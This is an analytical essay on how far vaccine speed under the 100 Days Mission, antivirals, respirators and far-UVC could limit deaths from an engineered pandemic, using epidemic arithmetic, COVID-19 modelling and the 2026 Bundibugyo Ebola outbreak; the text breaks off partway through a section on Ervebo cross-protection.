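# Vaccine speed, antivirals, respirators and far-UVC as limits on the deaths from an AI-enabled pandemic

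## How speed and transmission determine a pandemic's death toll

An engineered pandemic begins with a pathogen that people made or altered and then released on purpose. AI systems may raise the chance of such an event, since a model with enough knowledge of biology could help a person finish work they couldn't do before. Researchers call this increase in a person's chance of success "uplift". AI developers try to limit uplift with biosafety safeguards, such as having their models refuse certain requests or give some answers only to users whose identity the company has verified.

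Four other protections start to work only after a pandemic has begun. Under the 100 Days Mission, governments and vaccine developers aim to have a new vaccine ready for first authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognising a threat. Broad-spectrum antivirals work against several viruses, ideally including new ones. Stockpiled respirators would let essential workers do their jobs without breathing in the pathogen. Far-UVC lamps give off ultraviolet light of about 200 to 235 nanometres, which inactivates microbes in the air of an occupied room but barely penetrates skin and eyes.

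Expected deaths are the probability of a pandemic multiplied by its severity, meaning the number of deaths it causes once it has begun; AI safeguards act on the first factor and these defences on the second. If the defences could reliably hold severity down, the case for strict safeguards would weaken. How far they can do so depends on some fairly simple arithmetic, which starts from a second product:

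deaths = population × share infected × infection fatality rate

The infection fatality rate is the share of infected people who die. In a country of 100 million where 80% of people are infected and the infection fatality rate is 1%, 800,000 people die.

### How many people become infected

The share of people infected depends mainly on the basic reproduction number, R0, which is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune and nothing is done to slow the spread. In *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)*, Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019) list its main factors as how long a person stays contagious, the chance of infection at each contact, and the rate of contact. The rate of contact depends more on the society than on the microbe, so the same disease has a different R0 in different places. Textbooks usually give measles an R0 of 12 to 18, based on data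 mostly over 50 years old, but a 2017 review they cite found feasible values from 3.7 to 203.3.

The effective reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects, given existing immunity and protective measures. Vaccination lowers R but not R0, because R0 is defined for a population without immunity. An epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1.

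If nobody intervenes, R0 alone fixes the share of the population, z, that the epidemic will eventually infect:

z = 1 − exp(−R0·z)

This "final-size" equation comes from counting exposures. Suppose a fraction z of a large population becomes infected and each infected person exposes R0 people, including any who are already immune. That makes an average of R0·z exposures per person in the population. If exposures fall at random, the chance of receiving none is exp(−R0·z). The people who receive none are the fraction 1 − z who escape infection, so z = 1 − exp(−R0·z). No rearrangement isolates z, but a calculator can find it quickly by the method described in *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures*, which is to substitute z = 1 into the right-hand side, then substitute each result in turn until the value stops changing.

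The table gives the solutions for several values of R0, and again after some measure has cut transmission by a fifth throughout the epidemic.

| R0 | Share infected | Share infected after a 20% cut in transmission |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 31% | close to zero (R is now 0.96) |
| 1.5 | 58% | 31% |
| 2 | 80% | 64% |
| 3 | 94% | 88% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 98.0% |

The same measure can stop one epidemic and make almost no difference to another. Diekmann, Inaba and Thieme (2025), in *Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases*, point out that the share of people infected rises sharply as R0 increases just beyond 1. This is because of how often each person is exposed. With an R0 of 5, the average person is exposed about five times during the epidemic. Cutting transmission by a fifth reduces this to about four, which is still enough to infect almost everyone. With an R0 of 1.5, the average person is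 exposed 0.9 times, and the same cut reduces exposures by more than half, because each infected person passes on less and fewer people are infected.

To stop an epidemic from growing, a measure has to divide transmission by more than R0. Dushoff and Park (2021), in *Speed and strength of an epidemic intervention*, call this divisor the strength of an intervention. A barrier that blocks 75% of transmission has a strength of 4, so it can end an epidemic with an R0 of 3 but not one with an R0 of 6. The strengths of independent measures multiply. Immunity follows the same rule. With an R0 of 3, the epidemic starts to shrink once two thirds of people are immune, which is called the herd immunity threshold. Without intervention, it still goes on to infect 94% of the population, because the many people already infected at the threshold keep infecting others. A defence that arrives around the peak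 can therefore still spare up to a quarter of the population from infection.

Two of the equation's assumptions can make it overestimate the size of an epidemic. The first is that everyone is equally susceptible. *From Individual-Based Stochastic Epidemics to Heterogeneous SIR Equations* (2026) proves that, for a given average susceptibility, this assumption gives the largest possible epidemic. The second is that behaviour is fixed, although people stay at home when they see others dying. In *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026) fitted models with and without this reaction to data on deaths from the first wave of COVID-19 in 20 US locations. The models without it gave a larger final size in all 20, by a median of about 3 percentage points and at most about 8. They also prove that, in models of this type with the same R0, ignoring behaviour never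 makes the epidemic look smaller.

For a single wave with lasting immunity, then, the final-size equation gives an upper limit on total infections if R0 is right. But the models with fixed behaviour also underestimated R0, by a median of 1.26. If immunity fades, or the pathogen changes enough to infect people a second time, total infections can exceed that limit.

### How fast they become infected

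R0 does not measure how fast a disease spreads. A disease with an R0 of 3 could take days or years to pass from one person to the next. The useful measure of speed is the doubling time, which is how long the number of infections takes to double. The time needed to deliver any defence has to be compared with it.

The 100-day goal shows how much depends on it. The table starts from 1,000 infections, a figure chosen only for illustration, on the day health authorities recognise the threat, and assumes that infections then double unchecked.

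| Doubling time | Growth in 100 days | Infections on day 100, from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 140-fold | 140,000 |
| 7 days | about 20,000-fold | 20 million |
| 5 days | about a million-fold | 1 billion |
| 3 days | no longer meaningful | the epidemic has run out of people |

In the last row, the number of infections passes the world's population around day 70. Even a single infection, doubling every three days, would pass it just before day 100. Real growth slows earlier, as more people become immune, so the largest figures overstate the count on a given date. Even with that slowdown, a vaccine on day 100 arrives when an epidemic with a 14-day doubling time has barely begun, but after one with a three-day doubling time is over.

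A doubling time of three days is realistic. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, estimated that confirmed cases in European countries doubled every 3 days on average before strong measures took hold, with a range from 2.2 to 4.3 days. Most of the early literature had put the doubling time at 5 to 7 days. Over a month, cases grow 32-fold if they double every six days and about 1,000-fold if they double every three, so any government that planned on the slower figure greatly overestimated how long it had to act.

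Pellis and colleagues also measured how long governments had to wait to see whether an intervention worked. Infected people took several days to fall ill and several more to reach a hospital and get tested, so the effect of an intervention didn't show in case counts for at least nine days. After the British government asked people with symptoms to isolate on 13 March 2020, daily confirmed cases kept growing at the same rate for nine days, rising about eightfold. If a government found that its first intervention was too weak, it had to wait again to judge the next one.

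Speed and R0 are connected through the generation interval, the time between one person's infection and the infections they cause. If every interval has the same length T, infections multiply by R every T days. With a five-day interval, there are 20 generations in 100 days, and an R of 3 gives a doubling time of about 3.2 days. Real intervals vary, and researchers often know them poorly. Pellis and colleagues could read the growth rate off the case counts, but for one rate typical of Europe in March 2020 they obtained R0 values from 2 to 5, depending mostly on how much transmission they assumed to happen before symptoms.

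Because reducing transmission also slows an epidemic, modest measures against a highly transmissible pathogen can help more than their effect on total infections suggests. If nothing else stops the epidemic, a 20% cut that lowers R from 3 to 2.4 reduces the share of people infected only from 94% to 88%. Over 20 generations, however, cases grow by a factor of 40 million at an R of 2.4, compared with 3.5 billion at an R of 3, a nearly 90-fold difference. The epidemic therefore takes 100 days to reach the size it would otherwise have reached on day 80. That 20-day delay does very little good if nothing else is coming, but it may save a great many lives if a vaccine is on its way. Much of the benefit of respirators and cleaner air against a fast pathogen could come from this delay.

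### Fewer infections, or fewer deaths per infection

A defence can save lives by preventing infections or by making them less deadly. Respirators and far-UVC only prevent infections. Antivirals mostly make infections less deadly, though a drug taken before exposure can also prevent infection. Vaccines may do both. *Dynamic properties of Kermack-McKendrick-like models* shows that, in an epidemic model with hospital wards and intensive care, the hospital terms drop out of the final-size equation, so better treatment changes who survives but not the number of infections.

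Halving the infection fatality rate halves deaths at any R0, even at high values where a modest cut in transmission prevents few deaths. In the country of 100 million, with an R0 of 3 and a fatality rate of 1%, about 940,000 people die. A drug that halves the fatality rate for everyone saves 470,000 of them. Halving transmission, which lowers R to 1.5, saves about 360,000. Doing both reduces deaths to about 290,000.

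COVID-19 gives an idea of how much a pandemic's fatality rate can vary. *Variation in the COVID-19 infection–fatality ratio by age, time, and geography* (2022) estimates that the median rate across countries fell from 0.466% in April 2020 to 0.314% on 1 January 2021, before vaccines could have contributed much, and attributes the fall to better treatment. It also found that rates differed more than 30-fold between countries, largely because some had older populations. About 0.002% of infected seven-year-olds died, compared with about 20% of infected ninety-year-olds.

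The later fall was much steeper. *The real-time infection hospitalisation and fatality risk across the COVID-19 pandemic* (Ward, Fyles and colleagues, 2024) reports that England's infection fatality rate fell from a peak of 0.97% in January 2021 to 0.06% in April 2022. It attributes the fall to vaccination, immunity from earlier infection, better patient care and a change in who was catching the virus, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed. A milder virus cannot explain most of the fall, because the rate was already down to 0.11% in November 2021, at the end of the Delta period, and Delta put more people in hospital per infection than the variant before it. Deaths per infection can therefore fall roughly ninefold, but this took most of a year, a mass vaccination campaign and a great many infections.

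The two routes also affect each other. Hospitals have a fixed number of beds, and when patients arrive faster than they leave, some people die who would have survived if hospitals had been less full. Pellis and colleagues mention local hospital saturation as one possible reason why deaths in Italy at first grew faster than cases. Slowing an epidemic can therefore lower the fatality rate even when the final number of infections hardly changes.

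### What differs when someone chose the pathogen

All the measured values above come from natural diseases. Natural selection favors pathogens that spread, and killing the host is at most a side effect. Someone who wants to cause a pandemic can select traits for the harm they do, so the R0, doubling time and fatality rate need not resemble those of any recorded disease. The pathogen may appear in several places at once, leaving distant countries without the warning they usually get from the first outbreak. It may also resist stockpiled drugs and vaccines, since an attacker can find out what governments have bought.

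An average is a poor guide to what a defence is worth when an attacker can choose the pathogen. Suppose an antiviral prevents nearly all deaths from eight out of ten plausible viruses and none from the other two. If the virus emerges naturally, and all ten are equally likely and equally deadly, the drug cuts expected deaths by almost 80%. But an attacker who knows about the drug will pick one of the other two, and the drug will save nobody. A severity bound is a ceiling on deaths that holds even for the worst plausible pathogen, which makes it a stronger property than a good average. Pathogen-agnostic defences, which work without anyone knowing which pathogen is spreading, are more likely to provide one. Filters and ultraviolet light are the obvious candidates. A filter, for example, stops particles of a given size whatever they carry. But filters provide a bound only if enough people have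 them and wear them properly, and if they cut transmission by a factor greater than the R0 of a pathogen that nobody has seen.

It also requires that the equipment exists. Readiness is what a defence could deliver if a pandemic began today. Much of the optimism about these four defences concerns their potential, which is what they could deliver after further trials, factories and purchases. Years of investment before an outbreak can close the gap between the two. The gap is hard to close once an outbreak has started, because if infections double every three days, they grow about a thousandfold during a one-month wait for a product.

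## COVID-19 replayed with a vaccine at 100 days

The British government launched the 100 Days Mission in 2021, during its G7 presidency, and the G7 and G20 have since endorsed it. Much of the work falls to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international partnership that funds vaccine development and set out the same goal that year. In *Realising the 100 Days Mission*, a report that CEPI commissioned, Rodriguez-Rincon, Ward and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the goal is "not yet achievable".

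Supporters of the 100 Days Mission usually cite COVID-19 as evidence. The first thoroughly tested vaccine took 326 days, and a modelling study estimated that vaccination from day 100 would have prevented another 8.3 million deaths by the end of 2021. This result applies well to slow-growing epidemics but poorly to fast-growing ones.

### When the clock starts and stops

People who work on the Mission count the 100 days from different moments. Rodriguez-Rincon and colleagues count from when someone first recognises a pathogen with pandemic potential. CEPI's director of strategy, interviewed in Lucera (2026), *From pandemic to preparedness*, says the count starts only once a threat has been "detected and characterized". In *Progressing the 100 Days Mission for greater global health security*, Collin-Lefebvre (2025), another CEPI strategist, counts from the declaration of a global health emergency.

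Researchers published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 10 January 2020, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an emergency on 30 January. Starting the 100 days at the declaration instead of the genome's publication would have given vaccine developers 20 extra days, in which infections that double every three days grow a hundredfold. None of these definitions includes the weeks in which a pathogen spreads unnoticed. CEPI can do little about those weeks because, as it acknowledges in its strategy for 2027 to 2031, it has neither the money nor the mandate to lead on disease surveillance (CEPI, 2026).

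Definitions of the 100-day endpoint also vary. The usual target, which CEPI's *The 100 Days Mission* also sets, is a vaccine ready for authorisation and large-scale manufacture. Developers could meet that target before anyone outside a trial had received a dose. In a document on its theory of change, CEPI (2026) sets a stricter target, with vaccines "developed, authorised and deployed" within the 100 days. That would also require making doses and vaccinating people in that time.

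### Where the 326 days went

Designing a COVID-19 vaccine took very little of the time needed to get one authorised. Moderna injected its first trial volunteer on 16 March 2020, about 65 days after the virus's genome was published. Pfizer and BioNTech, who finished first, began their large efficacy trial on 27 July, around day 200. They announced that the vaccine worked on 9 November, around day 300, and the British regulator authorised it on 2 December, day 326.

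The large trial alone therefore took longer than the 100 days the Mission allows for the whole process. Such a trial has to wait until enough unvaccinated volunteers catch the disease to show a difference from the vaccinated group. Faster laboratory work can't remove that wait, so CEPI hopes to do much of the work before an outbreak and run the remaining steps in parallel.

Work on prototype vaccines relies on the resemblance between viruses in the same family. If researchers have already made a vaccine against one member, they should know which part of a new relative to target and how the body is likely to respond. Rodriguez-Rincon and colleagues count 40 viral families that infect humans. In its strategy, CEPI promises a head start on about three quarters of those considered high-risk, but its targets are more modest. It aims for four "virus family vaccine libraries" to reach proof of concept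 in 2031, and only in preclinical work, before any human trial. CEPI lowered this target after deciding to concentrate on fewer libraries. An attacker could also choose a pathogen from a family that no library covers.

Vaccine platforms are a second way to save time. A platform is a production method that stays the same while the ingredient specific to the pathogen changes. Messenger RNA, which Moderna and Pfizer both used, is the best-known example. Factories can keep their equipment, and regulators already know much of the platform's safety record, although they still need evidence on the new ingredient.

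Trials can also start faster if researchers have agreed the protocols and prepared the sites beforehand. In 2024, Rwanda began a trial of a Marburg vaccine 10 days after detecting an outbreak. CEPI cites this as evidence of what preparation can do, but Rwanda had access to existing experimental doses. For a new virus, a trial can't begin until a manufacturer has produced a small batch to clinical standards, even if the hospitals are ready. Defence and health officials raised this problem at an exercise in Kuala Lumpur in June 2026, which Rodriguez-Rincon and colleagues describe.

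Replacing the efficacy trial is the hardest way to save time. Regulators could instead authorise a vaccine based on an immune marker, a measurable response such as an antibody level that predicts protection. CEPI cites the precedent of a chikungunya vaccine, which regulators licensed using data on immune responses. But chikungunya is a known disease. With a new virus, nobody would yet know what antibody level protects people, and regulators would have to guess from related viruses. The guess might be good, but if it were wrong, they would find out from the first large groups they vaccinated.

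Finally, companies can begin mass production before they know whether the vaccine works. They rarely do this with only their own money, because a failed trial makes the whole stock worthless. The officials in Kuala Lumpur ranked advance financing for development and manufacture above every other priority. Some of this money was available in 2020, and the 326 days already reflect the time it saved, so providing the same funding again would not reduce them further.

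### The model behind 8.3 million deaths

The estimate comes from *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues, 2024). CEPI paid for the study, though the researchers report that they had full freedom over its design. They modelled 180 countries and territories, excluding China because of its size and because the epidemic was first detected there.

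Their model divides each population into people who are susceptible, infected but not yet infectious, infectious, or recovered, with a separate path through hospital for the severely ill. For each country, the researchers worked out how transmission must have changed over time to produce the excess deaths (those above the number expected in a normal year). The resulting curve reflects the effects of lockdowns, voluntary caution and new variants, but not immunity, which the model tracks separately.

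They then reran the simulation, changing only the start of vaccination, which they moved 232 days earlier to 20 April 2020. They assumed that each country gave out doses at its actual pace and that the vaccines protected people as well, and for as long, as the real ones did. Both assumptions are generous. Companies spent much of 2020 preparing to produce the doses that went out that winter, so repeating the same roll-out from April assumes that all that preparation also fits into the 100 days.

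On these assumptions, 8.33 million fewer people would have died by the end of 2021 (95% credible interval 7.70 to 8.68 million). This is in addition to the lives that vaccines actually saved, which *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimates at 14.4 million in the first year, based on officially reported deaths.

The benefit was uneven:

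| Country income group | Deaths averted (millions) | Deaths averted per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1.33 | 1.10 |
| Upper-middle | 1.94 | 1.70 |
| Lower-middle | 4.80 | 1.44 |
| Low | 0.26 | 0.41 |

Rich countries gained less because their real vaccination campaigns had already prevented over 8 million deaths. Many lower-middle-income countries had vaccinated few people when the Delta variant arrived in 2021, and an earlier start would have protected their populations in time. Low-income countries have young populations, and COVID-19 seldom killed young people.

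Barnsley and colleagues also tested what more factories and better health systems would add. In their manufacturing scenario, every country starts vaccinating on 20 April and never runs short of doses. In their delivery scenario, every country vaccinates at least 40% of its people within a year and gives boosters to 40% in the second year. They combined these scenarios with different assumptions about when governments lift restrictions. The table gives deaths averted in millions.

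| Restrictions | Vaccine at 100 days | With better manufacturing and delivery too |
|---|---|---|
| Kept as long as in reality | 8.33 | 11.01 |
| Lifted gradually, schools first | 7.12 | 10.30 |
| Lifted over two months once vaccination targets are met | 5.76 | 9.20 |

The well-known estimate of 8.3 million deaths averted is in the top row, which assumes that restrictions last just as long even though the vaccine arrives eight months sooner. Governments would surely have relaxed them earlier. In the bottom row they do, and countries spend an average of 70 fewer days under restrictions, so part of the vaccine's benefit is greater freedom and open schools rather than lives saved. The top and bottom rows differ by 2.6 million deaths, which is much more than the width of the credible interval around the 8.3 million estimate. That interval covers uncertainty in the model's parameters but not in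 how governments behave.

Barnsley and colleagues note that earlier vaccination could also have slowed or sped up the evolution of new variants. If a variant like Omicron, which partly evades immunity, had appeared sooner, the vaccines would have blocked less transmission and saved fewer lives.

The 8.33 million deaths averted are 57% of the excess deaths in the period, which implies a total of about 14.6 million and leaves some 6.3 million deaths. Even with better manufacturing, better delivery and unchanged restrictions, about 3.6 million people would have died. These are large reductions, but the remaining death toll is still in the millions for a disease that killed well under 1% of the people it infected.

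### What the trillions measure

Estimates of the money saved vary by a factor of more than ten, and can differ widely even within one publication. In the foreword to the report by Rodriguez-Rincon and colleagues, the chair of CEPI's board writes that a 100-day vaccine would have saved the global economy US$13 trillion. The summary two pages later says it would have avoided US$1.4 trillion in productivity losses.

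Barnsley and colleagues calculated the smaller figure. They took the working-age people who would have lived, counted the years each had left until 64, and valued every year at the country's average income. They estimated that hospitals would save a further US$63 billion.

The foreword gives no source for its US$13 trillion. Two global figures in the study come close: US$12.4 trillion if governments had lifted restrictions gradually, and US$14.35 trillion if they had kept them as long as they actually did. Both are values placed on the years of life saved, with each year multiplied by a sum that represents what people would pay to reduce their risk of dying. Neither is money that the economy would have had, and CEPI's 2024 announcement of the study, *100 days to save eight million lives*, reported the larger figure separately from productivity losses. The UK Government's first report on carrying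 out the Mission quoted an International Monetary Fund forecast that the pandemic would cost the world economy US$12 trillion over 2020 and 2021, and a vaccine could hardly have saved more than that.

These valuations also depend heavily on where people live. Valuing whole lives instead of years of life raised Barnsley and colleagues' estimate from US$14.35 trillion to US$22.61 trillion, with 57% of the higher figure in high-income countries. Dividing value by deaths averted gives nearly US$10 million per life in those countries and about US$70,000 in the poorest. The number of deaths averted is a better measure of what the vaccine would have done.

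### Why COVID-19 left time for a vaccine

A vaccine available on day 100 can only save people who would otherwise have died after that day, and most COVID-19 deaths came much later. The Delta wave, which accounts for much of the benefit in the model, came more than a year after the virus's genome was published. GloPID-R, an alliance of research funders, counts 2.3 million cases in April 2020 and over 68 million by 8 December, when the actual vaccination campaign began. The total grew thirtyfold in 232 days, doubling about every seven weeks on average. Wider testing inflated the later count, so true infections probably grew even more slowly.

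Yet the same virus had doubled every three days in Europe before strong measures took hold, and it spread more slowly afterwards because of restrictions and fear. The 8.33 million deaths averted therefore depended on both an early vaccine and measures that kept most people uninfected until they could receive it. Barnsley and colleagues fitted their model to what really happened, so every version of it includes those measures. They did not estimate what a vaccine at 100 days would achieve against a virus that people had failed to slow down.

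### From the first dose to a protected population

Even if the Mission succeeds, people would not be fully protected on day 100, because the body needs time to respond to a vaccine. The first vaccine that Britain authorised required two doses three weeks apart, and its trial measured full protection from a week after the second. If everyone on Earth had received a first dose on the day of authorisation, they would still have waited four weeks for the protection seen in the trial, though some protection came sooner.

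Making and distributing the doses took far longer. According to Barnsley and colleagues, by the end of 2021, over a year into the campaign, more than 90 countries had missed WHO's target of vaccinating 40% of their people, and more than 40 had not reached even 20%. Money was one cause. In *Avoiding Trillion-Dollar Delays*, Agarwal argues that affordable loans often reached poorer countries only after other buyers had taken the first production slots. He proposes a credit line with terms agreed in advance, which countries could draw on as soon as an emergency begins.

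A simple calculation indicates how much these delays would matter against faster pathogens. It assumes a world of 8 billion people who mix as one population, an R0 of 3, no restrictions, and 1,000 infections on day 0. Day 130 is roughly when people would be immune if everyone got a first dose on day 100. Day 190 allows three months after day 100 for manufacture, delivery and the immune response, which is much faster than any worldwide campaign against COVID-19.

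| Doubling time at the start | Infected by day 100 | Infected by day 130 | Infected by day 190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.002% | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 7 days | 0.25% | 5% | 84% |
| 5 days | 11% | 78% | 94% |
| 3 days | 93% | 94% | 94% |

Without a vaccine, 94% of people eventually become infected in every row. With a 14-day doubling time, a vaccine prevents almost all of those infections even if delivery takes three months. With a seven-day doubling time, the benefit depends heavily on how quickly the vaccine is delivered. A perfect vaccine that protected the whole world on day 130 would prevent about 95% of infections, but one that did so on day 190 would prevent only 11%. With a five-day doubling time, protection on day 130 is too late for most people.

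Real epidemics would take longer to reach everyone, because a virus needs time to travel between countries, but no vaccination campaign protects everyone on a single day either. The exact percentages therefore mean little. The abrupt drop in the vaccine's value matters more. A delay of 60 days makes no practical difference in the first row but decides the outcome in the second.

If COVID-19 had spread in the same way but had an infection fatality rate ten times as high, a vaccine at 100 days would still have prevented 57% of the deaths. It would have prevented 83 million deaths instead of 8.3 million, and about 63 million people would still have died. In the table's seven-day row, about 370 million people are infected by day 130, before even a flawless vaccine has fully protected anyone. Nearly 4 million of them die at a fatality rate of 1%, and about 37 million at 10%. A deadlier disease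 would probably make people more careful, which would slow its spread by an unknown amount.

A vaccine at 100 days therefore doesn't limit deaths to any particular level by itself, but slowing the epidemic modestly can make it far more valuable. In the same calculation, if infections double every seven days instead of every five from the first day, the share of people infected by day 130 falls from 78% to about 5%. Slowing the epidemic that much requires cutting transmission by roughly 20 to 27%, depending on how much the time between one infection and the next varies.

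## The 2026 Bundibugyo outbreak as a test of the 100-day goal

In 2026, an outbreak of Ebola disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) tested the 100 Days Mission. It was caused by Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of Ebola virus that people catch mainly through direct contact with the blood or other body fluids of an infected person. The virus had emerged only twice before, in 2007 and 2012, and no regulator had licensed a vaccine against it. *Ebola outbreak update as of December 1* (Herriman, 2026) reports 12,484 confirmed cases and 6,162 deaths in the DRC. Only the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 was larger.

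There was still no authorised vaccine on day 100. It was day 197 before researchers started testing a vaccine designed for this virus in people at risk of catching it.

### The response by date

CEPI counts the 100 days from 17 May, when WHO declared an international emergency. WHO had first heard of a deadly illness in Ituri province, in the north-east of the DRC, on 5 May, according to *Donor dependency and pandemic readiness*. The virus had already spread considerably before the count began. When the DRC declared an outbreak on 15 May, it reported 246 suspected cases and 65 deaths.

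| Day | Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|---|
| −12 | 5 May | WHO receives the first report |
| 0 | 17 May | WHO declares an international emergency |
| by 14 | late May | CEPI awards its first vaccine contracts |
| about 68 | late July | First volunteer receives a Bundibugyo vaccine |
| 75 | 31 July | WHO's advisers recommend an efficacy trial of Ervebo, an existing Ebola vaccine |
| 100 | 25 August | Two Bundibugyo vaccines are in early trials and none has authorisation |
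| 159 | 23 October | The efficacy trial begins with Ervebo |
| 197 | 30 November | The first Bundibugyo vaccine enters the efficacy trial |

The early steps were quick by historical standards. *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) reports that the first volunteer received a dose 80 days after the first reported case. The same step took more than twice as long in the West African epidemic, even though work on a vaccine had already begun. Lurie and Kelland work for CEPI, which was appealing for money at the time, but anyone can check the dates they compare.

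That first dose was given in a Phase 1 trial, which tests safety and immune response in a small group of healthy volunteers and can't show whether a vaccine prevents disease. By day 100, two vaccines had reached this stage: ChAdOx1 BDBV, which the University of Oxford and the Serum Institute of India developed with the technology behind the Oxford/AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine, and Moderna's messenger RNA vaccine, mRNA-1469. The trial that would test whether either of them worked was still a draft protocol.

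That trial, named Tumaini, can test several vaccines under one set of rules, so researchers don't have to set up a new trial for each. It uses ring vaccination, in which staff offer the vaccine to contacts of confirmed patients. It began with four volunteers, who received Ervebo. dpa-AFX's *WHO Recommends Two Additional Ebola Vaccines For Testing In DR Congo* reports that results are likely in early 2027. If regulators authorise a vaccine on 8 April 2027, it will have taken 326 days from the emergency declaration, as long as the first COVID-19 vaccine took from the publication of the virus's genome.

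### How fast the epidemic grew

Confirmed cases rose from 3,605 on 30 July, the figure that Langtree (2026) gives in *Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak Updates*, to over 12,100 on 30 November. The total therefore doubled about every ten weeks on average. This average conceals a large change during the outbreak:

| Period | New confirmed cases per day | Time for the total to double at that pace |
|---|---|---|
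| 2 to 24 June | 28 | 16 days |
| 24 June to 17 July | 49 | 3 weeks |
| 17 July to 26 August | 92 | 4 weeks |
| 26 August to 17 November | 70 | 12 weeks |
| 17 November to 1 December | 62 | 19 weeks |

The starting figure of 378 cases on 2 June comes from *Outbreak of Ebola Disease Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (Zomahoun, Boyd and colleagues, 2026). The counts for 26 August and 17 November come from WHO's outbreak bulletins, *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

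From late August, the number of new cases per day stopped growing and then fell slightly, which implies an R of about 1 or just below. Isolation, contact tracing, safe burials and people's own caution had presumably slowed the virus that much without a vaccine. But confirmed cases can also level off when laboratories and search teams reach their capacity. Reuters' *Congo’s Ebola cases exceed 12,000 as responders struggle to contain outbreak* cites data showing that only 15% of new cases were contacts the health authorities already knew about. Reuters also analysed satellite images and found that the official death toll may be far too low in two of the worst-hit areas.

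By 26 August, one day after the 100-day deadline, the DRC had confirmed 5,794 cases and 2,786 deaths. About 3,400 more deaths, 55% of the total, were confirmed by 1 December. A perfect vaccine given to everyone at risk on day 100 could have prevented at most about 3,400 of the deaths confirmed so far. The true number would be lower because some people who died in September had caught the virus in August.

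### What was fast and what was slow

Manufacturing went well. The Serum Institute had made enough of the vaccine's active ingredient for the first trials 14 days after getting the materials it needed. By the end of November, it had produced about 620,000 doses, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). For comparison, vaccinators in the DRC gave Ervebo to a little over 200,000 people during the Ebola outbreak of 2018 to 2020.

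But the Serum Institute was working with a production method it had used many times, and the candidate that experts liked best had no such advantage. On 28 May, advisers to WHO (2026) judged that the most promising vaccine was a single-dose one from the International AIDS Vaccine Initiative (IAVI), which they expected to need seven to nine months before an efficacy trial. Like Ervebo, it uses a modified livestock virus to carry a surface protein of the target virus. *Filovirus vaccines as a response paradigm for emerging infectious diseases* recounts a 2013 experiment in which a single dose of such a vaccine protected every macaque. In 2026, there was still no version ready for human trials.

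The same advisers thought ChAdOx1 BDBV could be ready for efficacy testing in two to three months, but it took six. CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026) gives a fairly frank account of the causes of delay up to day 100.

One was animal testing. WHO's advisers wanted more animal data on ChAdOx1 BDBV before they would give it priority, but few laboratories could do the work, and CEPI had to find new partners. Such experiments are also harder to interpret because the virus doesn't kill every unvaccinated macaque, so a vaccinated animal that survives might have survived anyway.

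Moving blood samples between countries caused another delay. Laboratories use blood from survivors to develop and check their antibody tests. The Uganda Virus Research Institute, part of CEPI's laboratory network, had suitable samples, chemicals and test methods before the outbreak. But sending samples abroad required legal agreements and secure transport, which officials had to arrange during the emergency. At day 100, CEPI acknowledged that it still could not measure an immune response to the virus quickly. This matters beyond the outbreak, because the main hope for avoiding a long efficacy trial is to authorise a vaccine based on an immune marker.

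The wait for the efficacy trial was the longest delay. It was long even for Ervebo, a vaccine that already existed and was held in a global stockpile, where about 80,000 doses were due to expire before the end of 2026. WHO's advisers did not recommend an efficacy trial until day 75, and the first volunteer received a dose 84 days after that. CEPI's *Final preparations underway for pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial* (2026) shows that on 13 October the organisers were still waiting for ethical and regulatory approval.

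In a November bulletin, WHO called insecurity the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. That month, heavy fighting trapped health workers in a maternity ward for more than 24 hours, according to Yeni Safak's *Democratic Republic of Congo's confirmed Ebola cases top 12,000*, and WHO temporarily moved its team out of the area. But conflict can't explain the whole delay, because a trial of treatments for the same disease began in July, three months before Tumaini.

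Money also came late. WHO and the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) asked for $518 million for the response from June to November, and by 24 August donors had paid out $333 million. CEPI said it needed another $128 million to keep the late-stage vaccine trials on schedule. The WHO and Africa CDC plan for the following six months costs $1.576 billion, three times as much as the first.

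If only 15% of new patients were already on a contact list, even an effective vaccine given to everyone listed could directly prevent at most 15% of cases. With R close to 1, that might be enough to make the epidemic shrink, but many contacts will already be infected when they are vaccinated. Lurie and Kelland concede that contact tracing and case reporting were too weak to support an effective vaccine roll-out.

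### Whether Ervebo protects against Bundibugyo

Ervebo protects against the Ebola virus that has caused most large outbreaks. It trains the immune system to recognise a surface protein, and about two thirds of that protein's amino acids are the same in the Bundibugyo version. Some cross-protection is therefore plausible, but how much is hard to predict.

The early animal results conflict. *Antibodies Cross-Reactive with Bundibugyo Virus in Ferrets Vaccinated with Ebola Virus Vaccine* (Wight, Schulz and Banadyga, 2026) summarises two experiments on macaques. In one, the Ebola vaccine protected three of four animals. In the other, a blend of that vaccine and a similar one against Sudan virus, a third member of the group, protected only one of three, while the two vaccines given one after the other protected three of three. These results are weak evidence because the groups were small and some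 macaques survive the virus unaided. Wight and colleagues also found that their own vaccinated ferrets had antibodies that bound to the Bundibugyo protein, at a level about 3.4 times lower than for the Ebola protein.

People show a similar pattern. In *Cross-reactive Bundibugyo antibody responses after licensed Ebola vaccines*, Lhomme, Wiedemann and colleagues (2026) tested 179 blood samples from a West African vaccine trial. Four weeks after vaccination with Ervebo, the median antibody response to Bundibugyo was about a sixth of the response to the Ebola virus. After three months, it was about an eighth, according to CIDRAP's *Existing vaccines induce antibody response against the Ebola virus*.

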